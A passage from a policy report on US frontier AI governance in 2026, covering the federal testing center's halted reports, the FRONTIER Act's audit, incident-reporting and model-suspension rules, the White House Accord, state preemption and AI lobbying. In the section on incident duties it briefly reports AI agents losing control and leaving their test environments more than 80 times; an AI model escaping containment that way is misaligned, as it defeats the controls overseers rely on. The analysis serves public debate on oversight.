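Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that security should count for more in testing. The NSA can build tests from secret knowledge of how foreign hackers operate, which a civilian team may not have. Keeping the tests secret also stops developers from preparing their models for them. Publishing detailed results might show a criminal which model to use for a particular attack.

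White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Wall Street Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" in which agencies were working closely together. She praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She did not explain in either statement why the center's reports had to stop.

Security is a better reason to keep methods secret than to withhold all results. Britain's institute published how often Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, and under what conditions, without explaining how to attack a real one. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a hostile government can test them itself. The order's classified process covers only cyberattacks, so it gives no obvious reason to withhold findings on political bias in Chinese models.

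Budd took a similar view in his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that AI systems need protection from foreign governments, but asked that the center be allowed to keep working alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers as well as businesses choosing a model. Such findings could also help the states. California's Attorney General has no testers of his own and could use a federal assessment to check whether a developer had described its model's dangers truthfully.

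OpenAI also defended the center and asked for it to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI had reason to prefer the center, which it already worked with, to security officials, who might find a model too risky and delay its release. OpenAI's support therefore isn't evidence that the center is independent, though it suggests that developers take the center's testing seriously. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation.

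In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In October, however, the center joined the NSA and CISA in publishing voluntary advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers can use such advice, but the public can't learn from it how any particular model performed.

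Information about the new testing process is also hard to get. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to release key documents.

### Answering to the White House

By October the government had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage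 the center.

On 8 November AP reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The Information's report, which drew on a White House official and a senior Commerce official, makes their account more credible. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding.

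Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Supporters of the move expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. British testers do benefit from direct access to the Prime Minister's office, and a small unit inside a standards agency can easily be ignored. But Britain's institute still publishes its findings. The American center's public reports had stopped before it moved closer to the president, so outsiders are less likely to notice if someone softens a conclusion.

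An informal arrangement adds to this problem because it leaves unclear who may change a report. Kratsios is both the Senate-confirmed director of the science office and an assistant to the president, a role that allows him to give confidential advice. Congress could find it harder to obtain the center's findings if he passed them on as an assistant to the president.

The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership for the benefit of the public.

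Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to settle in secret and at its own discretion. He thinks decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation.

### What a law could protect

No statute establishes the center, so the executive branch can rename it or change its tasks without asking Congress. H.R. 9363 would establish it in statute. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to go further and define the center's roles, partly to stop a later administration from assigning it work on diversity and discrimination. Such a definition could protect the center's mission from political change but also narrow it.

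A founding statute would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026. The president could still ask the NSA to run its own tests, and a center established by law can still have an acting director and very little money. Even if a law names a sum, Congress usually has to appropriate it separately. To protect the center's role, the statute would also have to guarantee it access to the models other agencies test and a part in setting the threshold for covered models.

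A fixed term for the director would address what happened to Burns only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. Such limits may not survive in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. Congress might have a better case for protecting the testing center's director, because the center mainly measures and advises, while the bureau writes and enforces rules. Even then, a fixed term wouldn't stop a director from resigning or help while the post is vacant. A deadline for naming a permanent director would be easier to defend in court and would have mattered more after July.

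A duty to publish would most directly address the order to stop issuing reports. The law could require a public summary within, say, 60 days of each test, stating which model the center tested, which abilities it looked for, how much time and computing power it allowed, and what it found. The tasks themselves and any details useful to an attacker could go into a classified annex. Officials who wanted to withhold the whole summary would have to give Congress their reasons in writing.

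The America First Policy Institute has proposed a less public alternative, a quarterly report on AI development and international competition with a classified annex. It would go to senior national security officials and the leaders of several congressional committees. The report would make it harder for the White House to keep Congress uninformed, but state attorneys general, auditors and customers would still not have the results.

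Even if the law required the center to publish reports, a director who fears dismissal could comply with vague summaries. The law could reduce this risk by letting the center's technical staff approve the text without White House clearance and attach a dissent if a superior changes their conclusions. Congress would also have to fund enough testers to do the work.

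## June to December 2026: The federal bills and the voluntary accord

None of the state laws on frontier AI lets an official suspend a model because it is dangerous, and the federal testing center can only advise. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce that power. It would also make the largest developers hire licensed auditors and override much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress has not passed the bill, and one of its two main authors is rewriting it.

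### From a broad draft to a narrow bill

The bill grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft's rules for frontier developers resembled the state laws. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

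The draft would also have established the Commerce Department's testing center in law and given it $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, which is ten times what Congress gave the center for 2026. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. This limit on states would have lasted three years, and the audit and transparency rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

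Two industry groups supported the draft, while critics of the freeze included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

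On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). They had removed the sections on the workforce and research. The bill also omits two parts of the draft that matter for enforcement: the whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main provisions, and the testing center with its $300 million.

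### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with tests of revenue and spending, all measured together with a company's affiliates. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The bill actually prints "10✖26", which is 260, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended number.)

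| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and send summaries of internal risks every three months |
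| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessments |

A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. The hypothetical research lab from the comparison of the state laws has a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $2 billion a year and takes in $20 million a year in revenue, so it would start in the lowest tier. It would reach $1 billion in spending after six months, but would need two and a half years to reach $50 million in revenue at $20 million a year. Until then, it could build a model as dangerous as any competitor's without a safety framework or an audit. Congress could fix this by deleting the revenue test for large developers, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford a safety framework and an audit.

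In other respects the bill treats such a lab more strictly than the states do. The lab could be fined for failing to report an incident, whereas California and New York fine only large developers. The bill would also apply its financial tests to the 36 months before the first day of each month, while the state laws use the previous calendar year. If the lab launched a popular product in February 2027 and earned $270 million that month, it would become a large developer on 1 March under the bill, but not until January 2028 under the state laws.

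The definition of an affiliate has a possible loophole. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. On a literal reading, a company could put half its research into a subsidiary it owns directly and count only the other half. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, but adding a few words would remove the ambiguity.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run most of the system. This official could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years. The thresholds are supposed to cover only the developers that pose catastrophic risks, and to account for better algorithms. But better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which would take a new law from Congress. The European Commission,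 by contrast, can designate a dangerous model below its threshold.

### What the duties add to state law

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much broader than California's. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts even if nobody gets hurt, and so does any "loss of control" of a frontier model. OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents. The company admitted to California that this had happened more than 80 times in testing, so it might have had to report each one. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent that briefly left its test environment was never out of control.

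After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, called for adding language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the state laws leave most of the content to the company. The Under Secretary could require developers to run tests until the model stops improving, which would make the hypothetical developer's one-hour limit illegal even if its framework allowed it. To write that requirement, someone in the office would have to know that time limits affect test results.

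Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The audit rules largely copy Illinois's, including the ban on fees that depend on the result, but give auditors access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The developer would still choose the auditor, who wouldn't need a license.

### Licensed auditors for the largest companies

A very large developer would also have to hire an IVO. The yearly auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises were good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months and could look at models that the company uses only internally.

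Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't see the final version first and persuade the IVO to soften a finding. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO another 7 days to give an opinion on that answer. If new information overturned an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within a week. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check the results.

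An IVO would check whether a model has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model brings the public $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. It would pass even if the company had refused to buy a $10 million safeguard that would halve the risk, preventing an expected $500 million in damage. Under a rule that required every safeguard worth its cost, the model would fail. The bill's standard would also require safety testers to estimate a model's economic benefits, which is a job for economists, and the company is likely to supply the most favorable estimate.

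The consequences of ignoring an IVO's advice are also unclear. The bill penalizes a very large developer that doesn't hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to answer its report. But rejecting the IVO's recommendations is not a listed violation, as long as the company is honest about doing so. The Under Secretary might try to use regulation to require developers to follow the recommendations. Otherwise, the main legal consequence comes only when the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary within 72 hours.

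IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Dean Ball's plan for private governance offered immunity to developers that passed an audit, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives it to the auditor and leaves the developer liable. That is better for victims, who can still sue the company able to pay them. But a careless IVO has little to fear except losing its license, and it has a reason to be lenient because its client can hire another IVO. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, to report yearly on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

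### An Under Secretary with 180 days

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations, covering the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and how large a change to a model or framework must be to trigger new duties. For each set, the office would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing the final rule. A 60-day comment period would leave four months for everything else, starting with hiring staff. The office would also have to build a secure system for incident reports by the same deadline.

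Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The regulations would be due on 28 August, and large developers would need their frameworks and first audits by 1 March 2028. The 2028 deadline would stay the same even if the office were late with the regulations, so companies might have to write their frameworks before they knew the minimum requirements. The IVO assessments have no fixed start date. They become compulsory a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that has room for a client, so the duty would never begin if that didn't happen. If it took until December 2027, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO.

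The July bill sets aside no money for any of this. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the registration system. The bill creates a larger regulatory job than the June draft, which had matched its new duties with $100 million a year for the testing center. Congress could still fund the office through the ordinary budget, but the testing center's experience of asking for money this way isn't encouraging.

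The Under Secretary would also have little independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no fixed term. The bill also does not let the office test models itself, so the Under Secretary would depend on private testers for every measurement. The Under Secretary could read an IVO's full report and supporting materials and order another assessment. An arrangement with the testing center would be the obvious remedy, since it already has staff who know how to run such tests.

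### Who may halt a model

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and "imminent" covers both present and impending risks. An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. It would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, so a company couldn't evade the order by distilling the model into a new one.

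In the slowest case, an order would proceed like this:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary serves a provisional order on the company. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- **Day 10:** This is the last day for the company to ask for a hearing.
- **Day 40:** The Secretary, or a hearing officer acting for the Secretary, must have decided the case. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
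- **Day 45:** The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
- **Day 135:** The final order ends after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional objections to it. A company that earns half of its $40 billion yearly revenue from the suspended model would lose about $2.5 billion in sales over 45 days. Losses that large would make a threatened order more powerful than any fine in the bill, and dangerous if a Secretary wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

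Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge. A judge doesn't work for the president and has no political reason to favor or punish a company, but also has no technical staff and would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's. Courts can grant emergency orders within a day, but the time needed to prepare the case could still matter if a model were already attacking a power grid. A law could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once and having the order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within, say, a week. That would protect companies better than a 45-day wait and would be only a small burden on the government when its evidence was good.

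The FRONTIER Act's other safeguards vary in quality. The Secretary must send every order to several congressional committees within three days. The public would see only final orders, so it might not learn for weeks that a company had to suspend a model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. A technical assessment is required only before a final order, and only if the Secretary has already published a method for making one. A Secretary who never published methods could therefore skip the assessment. Congress should require the Secretary to publish the methods first, since companies could also use them to learn what to avoid.

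The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from informal orders with no written reasons and no right of appeal. The bill would not limit restrictions imposed on other grounds, such as those under export controls, so an administration could still try to restrict the same model by citing a different ground.

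### What a fine is worth

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p the probability that the government detects and proves a violation, and F the fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, F grows with time, because each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. The table shows what the maximum fines would mean for a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, or about $110 million a day.

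| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes of revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes of revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.9 percent of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 9 percent of daily revenue |
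| EU AI Act | 3 percent of yearly revenue, or $1.2 billion | 11 days of revenue |

At $1 million a day, the federal fine for a single violation would take 1,200 days, more than three years, to reach the EU's maximum. But if the company skipped a $1 million audit for a year, it could owe $365 million, so even a 1 percent chance of having to pay would make the audit the cheaper choice. The real chance is far higher because the missing report would be easy to notice.

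The fine is a much weaker deterrent for a company in a hurry. Suppose its framework requires 30 more days of testing before it releases a model that would earn $20 million in profit a day. Waiting would cost it $600 million. Releasing the model immediately and finishing the tests afterwards would be a 30-day violation, with a maximum fine of $30 million. The company would be $570 million better off even if the government was certain to catch it. The EU's $1.2 billion fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay was above 50 percent. American prosecutors could seek a larger total fine by counting several violations, or ask a court to order compliance, but they would have to act within the month.

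Detection matters more for hidden incidents. If the company concealed a loss of control for 200 days, the fine could reach $200 million. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost is $10 million, which may be less than the business it would lose by admitting the incident. Raising the chance of discovery to 50 percent would raise the expected cost to $100 million. Congress could raise the expected cost by the same amount by making the fine ten times as large, but competent investigators would also learn what went wrong. Whistleblower protections would also have made discovery more likely, but the sponsors dropped them in July.

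The same fine would equal a year's revenue for the small research lab after 20 days. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat large and small companies more evenly, though for a lab that earns almost nothing it would have to be a percentage of spending.

Only violating an emergency order could lead to prison, for up to ten years if the violation was willful. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the threat of prison might make them comply even where the fine doesn't.

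State attorneys general who chose to receive the federal reports could also sue under the act. This would add enforcement staff and give states information that California has had to subpoena. But a lawsuit by the federal Attorney General would pause a state's case about the same violations, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on them. A federal government friendly to a company could sue it, settle cheaply and perhaps end the state's case.

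### The White House Accord

While the bill waited in committee, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't depend on fines. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

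In the formula, F is zero. A signatory will keep its promises if they cost little, if it wants to do these things anyway, or if it fears bad publicity. The promise to use an outside auditor is probably the cheapest to accept, because Illinois will require large developers to have one from 2028. The hard cases are companies like the one that could earn $600 million by skipping a month of tests, because the accord gives them no financial reason to wait.

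The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told its customers that it followed the accord, a state attorney general might sue it for deception under ordinary consumer law. A company would avoid this risk by staying vague about what it has done.

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The force could coordinate agencies and put pressure on companies, but the president can't give it the power to fine them unless Congress passes a law. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, the force couldn't suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Clayton would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce to order the suspension.

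### The fight over state laws

The technology industry's top priority in Congress is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an early version, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That November, Trump and House Republican leaders tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025).

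On 11 December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband program. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list such laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). A president can direct lawsuits and attach some conditions to grants, but he can't repeal a state law.

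The administration used persuasion in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed HB 286, which used the same 10^26 threshold as California and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Large chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued employers that punished them.

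On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but it went no further than the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but it worked because Utah's leaders belonged to the president's party. It doesn't seem to have hurt the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, with voters, since he beat a sitting state senator in June's Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

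Elsewhere, states largely kept legislating on AI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that legislators introduced more AI bills than in 2025. But in May Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no authority to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The commission's argument is especially weak for frontier AI, because Congress has not yet created a federal scheme that state laws could conflict with.

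The FRONTIER Act would create one. Its July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers existing duties, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore continue to the extent that it rests on public nuisance or ordinary unfair competition law.

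The ban on state laws would protect every developer of an AI model, but the federal duties that replace those laws would apply only above 10^26 operations. The imaginary open-weight developer with a model of 4 × 10^25 operations would not have to give the federal government a catastrophic risk report, and no state could require one. Each time the Under Secretary raised the thresholds, more companies would have no state or federal rules on these subjects. Congress could avoid this by limiting the ban to developers that the federal duties cover.

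Supporters of preemption point to the cost of following many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Using its own assumptions, it estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate covers AI laws of every kind. Replacing the three similar state laws on frontier developers would account for a very small part of it, because they apply to only a handful of companies and New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds.

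A better argument for a federal rule is that a catastrophe caused by a model built in California would also affect other states, and only the federal government can combine company reports with intelligence on foreign threats. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He objects to shutting states out for three years, as the June draft would, and calls that period "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, whose ban has no end date.

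### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but leave stricter ones in force. She has not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

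A floor would work well for simple rules. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so the 72-hour federal deadline would replace it. California's whistleblower protections would stay because the July bill has none. Rules are harder to compare when a state demands reports within 48 hours, which is stricter than the federal deadline, but only for incidents that injure someone. The law would have to say whether courts should compare such rules one provision at a time or as a whole. Comparing single provisions would protect the public more, but companies might have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules for the same incident.

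Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, wants a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, and a floor can't guarantee that. Alan Butler of EPIC replies that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own. The incident rules show how this might work, since a federal definition that includes every loss of control, with a three-day deadline, already goes beyond anything the states have passed.

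Trahan's bargaining position improved in the November elections. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill expires with this Congress in early January, so she will have to introduce it again. House Democrats can then pass it alone, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted.

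The Democrats' plans are also unsettled. In September Trahan joined Don Beyer of Virginia in a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately on AI (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In November Beyer released an outline of a separate AI proposal with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

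Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Utah could keep the child protection plans and probably whistleblowers' right to sue, but it would lose the safety plans and incident reports for frontier models. If the federal law instead set only minimum standards, Utah could also require safety plans stricter than the federal ones, though Fiefia would have to shorten his 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

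## 2025–2026: Industry money, hiring and contracts as pressure on government

The lawmakers rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and the officials who would enforce it, deal constantly with the companies it would regulate. AI companies pay for lobbyists and election advertising, exchange staff with public agencies, lend unreleased models to government testers and sell AI to the government. These activities all have ordinary purposes, but they can also give a company influence over its regulator. They are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed a decision.

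Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has proposed a strict test for regulatory capture. A researcher has to say what the public interest would require, then show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move. Research on AI rarely meets this test. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Such interviews collect informed opinions about what companies do, but can't measure how often it works. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and argue that the companies' control of the public narrative and of regulation threatens the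 rule of law.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, watchdog group POGO's review of disclosures. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) totals the three companies' filings at $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

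The newer companies account for much of the growth in lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years.

Lobbying reports list subjects but usually not what a company asked for. OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department (the testing center's parent) and others about subjects including cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models. It may have wanted easier tests, or it may have wanted officials to understand how the tests work. Legislators also have good reason to consult companies, for example to learn whether they can investigate an incident within 72 hours.

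Much more money went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks with opposite aims dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 elections. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded the one that favors regulation. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

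| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Major funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, with about half of the donations |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

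Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Such spending also puts pressure on legislators the super PAC never attacks, because they can imagine being targeted next.

The first such target in AI was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who led 39 percent to 35 when most ballots had been counted.

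AI money probably did not decide the race. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, groups that favored AI safety spent well over twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher was already the favorite. He had endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, who had signed Bores's law, and at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company that had taken an interest in the seat.

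The advertising often had little to do with AI. Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir. Its first advertisement for a Texas candidate mentioned only "promoting American technology investment", according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The result of such a race is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI laws.

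Two other authors of state AI laws won seats in the House in November with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's broader 2024 law. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners held safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and a linked committee spent millions on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, benefited from over $2 million of Leading the Future's advertising and then came out in favor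 of state AI regulation. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate in the same election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler).

Money may still buy access, which helps opponents of a law more than its supporters because 41 reluctant senators can stop most bills. The industry also faces pressure from voters and its own employees. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

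Spending in favor of regulation raises the same question. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, won her primary in March with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. In June the commission's co-chairs rejected the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. A link between the spending and the rejection is only a guess. Foushee may have agreed with Public First all along, which would explain why it supported her.

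The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that Congress can't limit this kind of independent spending, so the main proposed safeguard is disclosure. Super PACs name their donors, but Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its own. Recent versions of the DISCLOSE Act, a bill Democrats have introduced repeatedly, would make groups that spend on elections name anyone who gave them more than $10,000.

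### Staff who move between laboratories and government

The American testing center can't match industry salaries, and Britain's institute recruited several of its leaders from the companies it tests. Elizabeth Kelly, the American center's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government for the companies until July 2026, two years after he left office.

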